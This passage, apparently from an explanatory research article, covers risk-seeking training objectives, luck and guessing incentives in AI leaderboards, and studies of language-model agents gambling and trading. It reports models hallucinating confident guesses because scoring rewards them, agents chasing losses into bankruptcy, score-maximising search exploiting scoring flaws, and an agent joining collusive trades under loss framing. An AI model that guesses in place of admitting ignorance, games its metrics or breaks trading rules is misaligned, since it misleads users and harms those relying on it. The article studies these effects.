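| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On maths and coding, training for the best of eight attempts lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.5 to 4 percentage points. On the puzzles, it greatly improved single-attempt accuracy. Ordinary training had stalled there because the models almost never found a correct answer to learn from. Gemma2-9B solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once with ordinary training, and 84% when trained for the best of eight.

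The drop in performance on easier tasks is avoidable. When Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, the model kept its gains on repeated attempts without losing performance on single attempts. In this schedule, risk-seeking temporarily aids exploration, and the final stage of training is risk-neutral.

### The entropic objective

A developer can also favour high rewards without choosing a number of attempts. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, does this with the formula used earlier for risk-seeking agents, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], also called the entropic objective. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward the model can get. Their algorithm, RS-GRPO, changes only the advantage, which becomes

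(1/β) × (exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)] − 1).

For the gamble with a 30% chance of 1, the objective is worth 0.54 when β = 2 and 0.71 when β = 4. A model choosing between this gamble and a sure 0.6 should therefore take the sure 0.6 at β = 2 and gamble at β = 4. Under this objective, unlike max@k, a mix of the two never scores higher than the better option, because E[exp(βR)] for a mix is a weighted average of its values for the two options.

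Jiang and colleagues nonetheless value the objective mainly for exploration. In one experiment, a simple program chose among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. It started near an action worth 0.6, while the best action, further away, was worth 1. The program stayed where it was when β was below 4 and found the best action when β was 4 or more. Because the rewards were fixed, the program wasn't learning to gamble. A high β made rare discoveries count for more during training. They also proved that raising β beyond a certain point slows learning.

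They then trained five language models and tested them on six maths benchmarks. RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by about four points on average compared with GRPO. It generally matched or improved pass@1, with gains of about two points for three of the models. However, it did worse on easy problems. For one model, 8% of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved and 3% went the other way, but 3% went from always solved to usually solved and 1% went the other way.

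Part of RS-GRPO's gain came from preserving variety that GRPO removes. With hundreds of attempts per problem, several models solved fewer problems after GRPO training than before it. RS-GRPO reversed this for some of them, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct still did no better than before training.

Jiang and colleagues also tested PKPO, which scored 16.7% on pass@1 and 36.6% on pass@32 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, below GRPO's 21.4% and 37.5%. They attributed this to PKPO's lack of negative advantages, arguing that a model's range narrows quickly when training reinforces good answers but never discourages bad ones. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues consider the absence of negative weights a strength of RSPO because it makes training more stable. Walder and Karkhanis published a second version of PKPO that does produce negative values and recommended trying both, so the disagreement may be about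 the version rather than about training on pass@k.

### Risk across prompts

These methods encourage risk in one sense but discourage it in another. Pass@k is concave in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so for a given average success rate it is highest when the model does equally well on every prompt. A model that solves one prompt 80% of the time and another never has an average pass@4 of 50%. A model that solves each 40% of the time has the same average success rate but an average pass@4 of 87%.

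*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) proves a similar result for a wider family of objectives. Its own method, multi-moment policy optimization (MMPO), minimises the average of f + f² + … + fᵀ over prompts, where f = 1 − p is the chance of failure. This is equivalent to minimising the expected number of attempts until the first success, with the count capped at T + 1. With T = 4, a model that solves one prompt 20% of the time and another 80% of the time needs 2.3 attempts on average, while one that solves both 50% of the time needs 1.9.

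For right-or-wrong answers, the methods differ mainly in how much they reward a small increase in p. The table gives this weight for prompts of different difficulty, relative to a prompt that the model solves half the time:

| Objective | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
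| Entropic, β = 2 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| MMPO, T = 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| pass@8 | 119 | 61 | 1 | 0.00001 |

Training on pass@8 gives almost no weight to prompts that the model already solves most of the time, which helps to explain why it can lower pass@1. The entropic objective and MMPO also favour hard prompts, but they still give some weight to easy ones.

On five maths benchmarks, MMPO raised the average single-attempt score of Qwen3-4B-Base to 47.6%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO and 45.9% for pass@k training. With 16 attempts, its lead over GRPO grew from 2.6 points to 4.0. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, its single-attempt lead over GRPO was only 0.8 points. Zhang, Xie and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so differences this small could be luck. MMPO also spread success more evenly across problems than GRPO did, as the proof predicts.

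### Searching for one record-breaking result

Some researchers train a model on a single unsolved problem and discard it afterwards. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, point out that the average attempt then doesn't matter. The model can fail almost every time, as long as it beats the existing record once. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains the open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, and costs about $500 per problem.

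TTT-Discover uses the entropic objective and adjusts β during training, because a high β makes early training unstable and a low one gives too little signal later, when improvements are small. The method also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions, judging each solution by the best result it has led to rather than the average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested these choices by having the model write a fast program for a graphics chip. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

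| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions? | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjustable β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjustable β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Training on average reward was barely better than no training, while the entropic objective beat the human record. But the objective made little difference unless the model could also build on earlier solutions. Each running time is the best from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

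TTT-Discover also improved the best known bound for a maths problem posed by Paul Erdős. In biology, it found a better-scoring method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity. A method that searches only for the highest score will also find any flaws in the scoring. Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the gene-activity result, cautioned that better scores on such benchmarks don't always lead to better biological insights.

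Later work also aims for a single best result. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) builds on the same entropic objective. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests changes, which a larger, fixed model carries out.

### Whether the risk-seeking carries over

In all the best-of-k and discovery experiments, a failed attempt wastes only computing time and a checker picks out the successes, so risk-seeking makes sense. If a developer then uses the same model where it gets only one attempt, it is still optimised for the best of many attempts, like the program that learned to aim close to the edge. The lower pass@1 scores for maths and coding in Walder and Karkhanis's experiments are a mild example.

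Scores on maths, code and puzzles can't show whether such a model would also take more risks in unrelated decisions, such as how to invest money. This seems doubtful with right-or-wrong rewards, because these methods then mainly change which prompts the model learns from and how varied its answers are, and never make the model choose between a safe payment and a risky one. Graded rewards give more reason for concern, because max@k can directly reinforce approaches that usually fail.

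Researchers could test whether risk-seeking carries over from training to other settings by training one copy of a model with GRPO, a second with a high-β entropic objective, and a third with max@k followed by a return to k = 1. They would then offer each copy a single choice between a sure payment and a risky one, in settings unlike its training. If the second copy accepted worse gambles than the first, the risk-seeking would have carried over. The third copy's choices would show whether a final risk-neutral stage removes it.

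## How leaderboards select for luck and for guessing

Training on max@k rewards a model for the best of several attempts. Developers often choose among whole models in a similar way, by training many versions and releasing the one with the highest test score, which is partly due to luck. Public leaderboards add to the pressure to come first, and many of the tests they use give credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting ignorance.

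### How much luck adds to the top score

Suppose n models are equally good, and each one's score is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that no score exceeds the true quality by more than xσ is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On average, the highest score is too high by 0.56σ with two models, 1.54σ with ten and 1.97σ with 25. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of models but in direct proportion to σ.

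Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated d points above another should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, calculate that after v votes a rating has a standard deviation of about 347/√v points. The table shows how many points the luckiest of several identical models gains on average:

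| Identical models tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 25 | 22 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A true lead of 17 points would win only 52.4% of votes, but it can be worth several places in a crowded ranking.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer picks the best of several training runs, or the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from one run. On a test of 500 questions, the score of a model that gets 70% right has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good models therefore looks about 3 points better than it is. Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right, which reduces this gain, by half if their scores have a correlation of 0.75. A developer can get an unbiased score by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions.

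### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues analysed about two million Arena battles, including 5,864 that they collected by using the site. They asked the anonymous models who had trained them, and found many unreleased versions. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could test several versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

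The researchers also entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. The margins do overlap, and they imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

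The two sides disagreed more about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper gives a gain of 100 points from testing ten. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The estimates differ mainly because LMArena simulated identical versions, while Singh and colleagues assumed that some versions were better than others. For 50 identical versions, Singh and colleagues' approximate formula gives 18 points, and the exact calculation gives 14.

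When versions differ in quality, most of the gain can be real. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3. The highest-scoring of 50 versions scores 47 points above the average version. Luck's share of that lead equals the noise's share of the total variance, 6.3²/(20² + 6.3²), or 9%. So about 43 points come from choosing a version that voters really prefer, and 4 come from luck. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same distinction and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

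That answers the charge that the scores are mostly luck, but not the charge of unfairness, because a developer who can choose among 50 versions has an advantage over an equally capable developer who tests only one. LMArena replied that all developers may test as many versions as its system can handle, and that larger laboratories test more because they develop more.

A version that Arena's voters prefer may be no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts whose answers are judged by a language model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on Arena itself. But in April 2025, in a statement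 quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

### How the ranking works now

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every version tested and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Developers can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete.

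According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has since September 2025 labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in. The developer didn't use those votes to choose the model, so the luck in them averages out to zero. If the old votes still count, an equal number of new ones halves the part of the score that came from luck. New votes don't remove the advantage of having chosen a version that voters really prefer.

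In July 2025 Arena also began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which widened the margins of error. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It corrects those votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the developer whose model had answered earlier in the chat.

Arena now gives each model a rank and a range of plausible ranks. The best plausible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest, and the worst comes from the opposite comparison. The range shows readers when a lead might be luck. But each model still has its own place in the list, and a few lucky points can decide which comes first.

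Another leaderboard, LLM Stats, subtracts three standard deviations of uncertainty from each model's estimated skill, so a model can't easily take the lead after a few lucky votes. But a developer who tests many versions equally often still gains from picking the highest-scoring one, because the subtraction lowers every version's score by about the same amount.

According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models since July 2026 with "AutoEvals", which use reward models built from users' past preferences. AutoEvals avoid the noise of individual votes. But if a reward model consistently overrates some kinds of answer, developers can select for those answers, and more testing won't correct the error.

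### When selection changes behaviour

If a developer tests ten identical models and releases the luckiest, users get the same model they would have got anyway. Noise in the votes doesn't favour erratic models either. Each vote records only which answer won, so two models with the same win rate have equally noisy ratings, even if one's answers vary much more in quality.

Selection favours gambling when the gamble decides the score. In the earlier example of 100 agents tested once each, one of the five gamblers nearly always ranked first. If the developer averaged 1,000 tests of each agent, a gambler would rank first only about 0.1% of the time, because gambling gives a lower average score. More testing therefore protects against selecting gamblers as well as lucky agents, provided the score is each agent's average result rather than its best.

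Selection can also encourage the developer to gamble, even if the released model is steady. Suppose one training method produces models whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points, and another produces models with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten is about 8 points above average with the first method and 31 with the second. If the second method's average model is 20 points worse, a developer who can test ten versions accurately should still prefer it, but a developer who can train only one version should not.

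### Why guessing pays

An exam rewards guessing if it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring helps explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

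Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. If it guesses, it gets 700 right and 300 wrong on average.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 600 |
| 1/3 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | −200 | 600 |

With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right is better than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), an answer that is right with probability p earns an average of

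p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 only above 75%, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises a model's average score, so a model that guesses isn't risk-seeking about its score. The risk falls on the user, because a wrong answer can be much worse than none. Where users can easily check answers, for instance by running tests on code, a guess does little harm and a zero penalty may be reasonable.

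Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains some errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that leaderboards based only on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. Developers who want to lead have this incentive even if they don't train on the benchmarks.

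Training on right-or-wrong rewards also teaches guessing directly. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a hard question. Four say "I don't know", three guess wrongly and one guesses correctly. The average reward is 1/8, so the guesses have an average advantage of +1/8 and the "I don't know" answers have −1/8, which makes the model more likely to guess after training. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess, the advantages become −1/4 for guessing and +1/4 for saying "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar argument about GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

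Grading is one cause of false answers, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model can also start giving them when it first learns to predict text, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that recurring patterns such as grammar don't cause this problem. The 2025 paper supports its case against current grading with a proof and a survey of benchmarks. It doesn't include an experiment that trains the same model with and without a penalty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

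### Tests and rewards that allow "I don't know"

Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranks models on 6,000 questions, using an index that scores a wrong guess below admitting ignorance. The sample prompt in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before they answer. It subtracts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering lowers the expected score unless the product is at least 80% confident.

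Researchers disagree about whether to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* keeps it secret to measure how often products decline to answer in normal use. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty and the confidence required to answer, because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one could each be best under a different unstated rule. Stating the rule also lets researchers test whether a model can follow it, by varying the confidence threshold and measuring how the model's answer rate and accuracy change. A model may decline more often without applying the threshold it was given, a distinction drawn in the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).

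Developers can also change the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state its confidence q along with its answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer is right with probability p, the model earns the most on average by stating q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that training with this reward made the stated confidence more accurate without making the answers less accurate.

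*TIAR* (2026) instead adjusts the advantages used in training to teach models when to decline. It tests them on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing context. The main measure combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. A model that declines everything scores perfectly on the first but poorly on the second.

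### Forecasting contests

The squared penalty that Damani and colleagues use comes from forecasting, where it is called the Brier score. A forecaster who wants the best average Brier score should report the probability they believe. Paying only the top scorer removes this incentive. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

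Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and nine of them report 60%. Each forecaster's score is 1 minus the squared error, and ties split the prize equally. The table shows the tenth forecaster's options. The last column is for a lottery designed to restore honesty:

| Report | Average score | Chance of winning if top score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
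|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.76 | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 60% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 60% | 8.4% |

If the other nine forecasters honestly report 60%, the tenth can avoid a ten-way tie by exaggerating. Even a report of 61% makes it the sole winner whenever the event happens. But if the other nine all report 100%, the tenth can win 40% of the time by honestly reporting 60%, because it then wins whenever the event doesn't happen.

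Asking more questions discourages large exaggerations but not small ones. With 100 independent events like this one and nine honest rivals, a forecaster who reports 70% every time wins about 13% of contests, barely more than an honest forecaster would. One who reports 61% every time wins about 46%.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that forecasters in real contests do misreport their beliefs. Their solution is the lottery in the table. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

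(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster's chance of winning now rises linearly with their own score, so honest reporting is best again. With several events, the organiser draws a winner for each one and gives the prize to whoever wins most often. Honest reporting is still best if the events are independent.

The lottery's drawback is added luck. On a single event, a forecaster who scores 0.1 more than each of nine equal rivals has an 11% chance of winning instead of 10%, so the organiser needs many events to identify the best forecaster reliably. Ordinary contests also have this problem, even when nobody exaggerates. In simulations for *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) found that the winner of a large contest is less likely than one might expect to be among the most accurate forecasters.

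## Whether language-model agents gamble more in competition

Forecasters may exaggerate in contests because they know only the top score wins. A language-model agent, meaning a language model that acts over many steps with tools, money or moves in a game, could do the same if told that only first place counts. Researchers have had such agents play poker, bet on slot machines and trade with real money, and some of the agents took large risks. But these studies prompted finished models and didn't train them on the results, so they can show how a model is already disposed to act in a contest but not how training on wins would change it.

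To show that a competitive prompt makes a model gamble more, researchers should have the same model play the same game under two rules, one that rewards its score and one that rewards only its rank. They should also randomly assign whether it starts ahead or behind, because in ordinary play a model that gambles while behind may have fallen behind by gambling.

### Aggressive play in poker

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each table had six players with 1,000 chips each, and two of them posted forced bets (blinds) of 5 and 10 chips in every hand. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, and another 30 against the five other models.

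| Model | Hands won against copies | Average win (chips) | Hands won against other models | Average win (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 413 | 30.8% | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 205 | 19.2% | 168 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 165 | 18.7% | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.9% | 62 | 12.9% | 125 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0% | 25 | 12.1% | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 28 | 8.1% | 163 |

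GPT-5.4 was the most aggressive. Against its own copies, it chose to enter about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%. Against other models it won more often, taking 30.77% of hands, nearly twice an equal share, but its average win was two-thirds smaller.

That shift doesn't look like risk-seeking. When cautious opponents fold, the player who raised wins the blinds, so entering more hands can raise a player's average result as well as its variance. A chess engine that chooses complicated lines against a weaker player gains in the same way. The win figures also leave out how many chips each model lost. GPT-5.4 lost about 42% of the hands it entered against other models, so it may not have finished with the most chips even though it won a high share of hands.

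GPT-5.4 entered even more hands against other models than against copies of itself, and Gemini entered fewer. The other four didn't change significantly. But the two settings were equally competitive and differed only in the opponents. The prompt included no mention of a prize or ranking, only an instruction to choose a legal action after considering position, the odds and everyone's chips.

Rong and colleagues came closer to assigning standing in another part of the study, where they cut one model's chips to 500 or 100 and left its opponents with 1,000. Most models then entered fewer hands, and several raised less often. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less when it had only 100 chips, while Gemini hardly changed. These results don't suggest that the models gambled more when they were short of chips, although each condition had only ten runs.

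Being short of chips is not always a reason to gamble, so caution with few chips isn't evidence against a tournament effect. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (Li and Huang, 2026) analyses a three-player tournament that pays $750,000 for first place, $250,000 for second and nothing for third. The standard way to value chips, the Independent Chip Model, assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals its share of all the chips. With equal stacks, each player's expected prize is therefore $333,333.

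If one of these players bets all its chips against another and wins, it holds two-thirds of the chips and can expect (2/3 × $750,000) + (1/3 × $250,000) = $583,333. If it loses, it gets nothing. It needs a 57% chance of winning the hand for the bet to be worthwhile. If only first place paid, it would need 50%, because winning would double its chance of the prize and losing would eliminate it. A player paid for each chip would also need 50%.

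When poker continues until one player has all the chips, a winner-take-all prize gives players no more reason to gamble than paying them for each chip they hold, and a prize for second place gives them a reason to be cautious. If the game instead stops after a fixed number of hands and the largest stack wins, a player who is behind has a reason to gamble because there is limited time to catch up. Rong and colleagues' prompt specified neither stopping rule, so their results don't show how the models would respond to either.

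### Chasing losses and chasing goals

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) studied models that gambled alone. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1-8B, started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. Each bet lost 10% on average, so the best plan was to stop immediately. When every bet was $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72% across models.

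Lee and colleagues measured the average bet as a share of the balance, how often a bet was at least half the balance, and loss chasing, their term for how much the bet's share of the balance rose after a loss. After a single loss, that share rose by 58% when models chose their bets, compared with 10% when bets were fixed.

They caution that this share can rise simply because the balance falls. A fixed $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11.1% of the $90 left after a loss, which accounts for the 10% rise under fixed betting. The effect is stronger for larger bets. A model that loses $40 out of $100 and bets $40 again has raised the bet's share of its balance by two-thirds without betting more. A 58% rise therefore shows greater exposure to ruin, but not necessarily larger bets.

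To find out which freedom did the damage, the researchers gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one more at a time:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model chooses a bet of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model chooses a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model chooses a new bet of up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

The jump came when the model could change its bet after a loss, partly because it then played longer. It usually quit after its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet.

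A second task separates risk from average loss more cleanly. In each round, models could leave safely or choose one of three losing gambles. The most variable gamble had the same average loss as the least variable one, so it was a mean-preserving spread. Asking the models to set their own profit goal raised the most variable gamble's share of choices from 26–32% to 38–42% and nearly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19% of games to 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward made no clear difference.

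This study is some of the best evidence that prompts can make models seek variance. It bears on tournaments because a goal, like first prize, makes the payoff jump at a threshold instead of rising smoothly with the score. But a gambler who only wanted to reach a fixed sum would stop on reaching it, whereas models given a goal prompt raised their targets during play in nearly half the games, or in 25% to 37% if only explicitly stated goals count. They may have associated goals with ambition rather than worked out the best way to reach one. They also had no rivals, so the study can't show how they would respond to being ahead or behind.

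### The Alpha Arena trading contests

In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 launched Alpha Arena, a competition in which six models each had $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks. They could use leverage, which multiplies both gains and losses. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, and the other four with between $4,126 and $5,799. Reports differ on the losers' exact balances. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss at 63%, while ForkLog's figure implies 59%.

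Nof1's prompt to its trading models did not describe a tournament, although the public saw one. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 explains that each model's only goal was to maximise profit. A published sample of the prompt gives the model market data and details of its own account. The instructions also encouraged fewer, larger positions and tied their size to the model's stated confidence, so they may have caused some of the risk-taking.

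Models given identical instructions took very different amounts of risk. Nof1 found that Qwen, which won, consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's, and reported the highest confidence. The agents at the top of a leaderboard tend to be ones that made large bets, as in the earlier example of selecting the best of 100 agents. The same should be true at the bottom, but GPT-5 came last with much smaller positions. Six results are too few to establish a pattern either way.

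The next season, Season 1.5, came closer to testing competition. From late November to early December 2025, eight models traded US technology stocks in four separate contests. Each model had $10,000 per contest. One contest used a baseline prompt, one told models to be defensive, one involved high leverage, and one let models see how their rivals were doing. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor, only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital.

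Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 returned 34.6% in the contest where it could see its rivals, compared with 3.7% in the defensive contest, 1.9% with high leverage and 0.5% in the baseline. It made 158 trades in the rival-aware contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. But the number of trades doesn't measure risk, since one large, leveraged position can be riskier than a thousand small ones. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) adds that the experiment can't establish whether Grok traded little because it saw its rivals or because of market conditions.

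Nof1 doesn't appear to have published a comparison of each model's leverage and position sizes in the rival-aware and baseline contests, which would help show whether rivals made models take more risk. Lu reports in *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student research paper, that the rival-aware prompt showed each model its rank and also told it to aim for first place instead of long-term growth. Any difference in risk-taking could therefore come from the rank information, the new goal or both.

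Returns can't replace the missing figures, because returns can differ even when average leverage is the same. Lu reports that DeepSeek's average leverage was 9.4 in both the baseline and defensive contests, but it lost $5,053 in the baseline contest and gained $730 in the defensive one.

### Why two weeks reveal so little

Fund managers often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of returns. Suppose eight traders compete, and their returns are independent and follow bell curves. Seven have no skill and the same leverage. The table shows how often the eighth finishes first:

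| The eighth trader | After two weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Skilled, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 | 16% | 39% |
| Unskilled, with twice the leverage | 26% | 26% |

After two weeks, doubling leverage raises a trader's chance of winning much more than skill does, but it also doubles the chance of coming last. A longer contest favours skill because average gains grow in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. Real models often hold the same assets, so their returns are not independent and the exact figures would differ.

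Grok's profits in all four contests may be no better evidence of skill than a single win, because the contests covered the same two weeks and the same few stocks. One lucky view of the market could have produced all four profits. Nof1 warned before the first season ended that early successes might be luck, and that rankings had changed between its test runs.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that even a year of results from a single run was not enough to distinguish most models from one another.

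The 2026 benchmark also found no run with a significant alpha, which is the return not explained by exposure to the market. Some agents beat the US stock market, but a simple trend-following rule earned more than any of them.

### Larger records of risk-taking

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed thousands of trading agents for about six months. In one of their two fleets, users set each agent's appetite for risk on a five-point slider. Each step up the slider added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage. Market conditions and the agent's recent profits and losses had much less effect on the size of its positions. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets.

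If agents commonly took bigger risks after falling behind, recent losses should have had a clearer effect. But an agent's own losses only roughly indicate its standing, and these agents weren't rewarded by rank. The finding is more useful as a warning that an agent's settings can determine how much risk it takes, even though an observer might attribute the risk-taking to the model or its rivals.

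Volatile agents don't always win. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten agents earned points called karma over many rounds. The average gain per round, divided by its standard deviation, was above 2.2 for two of the top three agents and below 0.4 for the bottom two. Part of this gap is automatic, because a higher average gain raises the ratio even if variability stays the same. The bottom two also relied on a harmful strategy that lowered their average gain and made their gains less steady, so their volatility wasn't just an unlucky gamble.

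### A test that would settle the question

Several studies include parts of the experiment needed to answer this question. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) told eight models that they were ahead of or behind a peer, either slightly or by a lot, and paired each message with every possible move by the peer. The models then chose how to allocate points. One option gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, while another took 1 point from the model and 6 from its peer. Some models gave up points to hold back the peer, and others took as many points as they could. Every option had a guaranteed result, so the experiment measured how many points models would give up for a lead, not how much risk they would take.

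*Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation* (2025) provides a prompt that gives each trading agent its rank, its distance from the top and the leaders' results. Researchers could reuse it, but they would need to choose the ranking measure carefully, because an agent ranked by its Sharpe ratio, for example, gains nothing from variance alone.

The wording of prompts also needs care, because telling a model that it is behind might change its behaviour whatever the prize. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), describing a situation in terms of losses instead of gains made a trading agent 15 percentage points more likely to join collusive trades, though that is rule-breaking rather than risk-taking. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has models play AI developers in a race and varies the level of risk rather than how the game rewards players.

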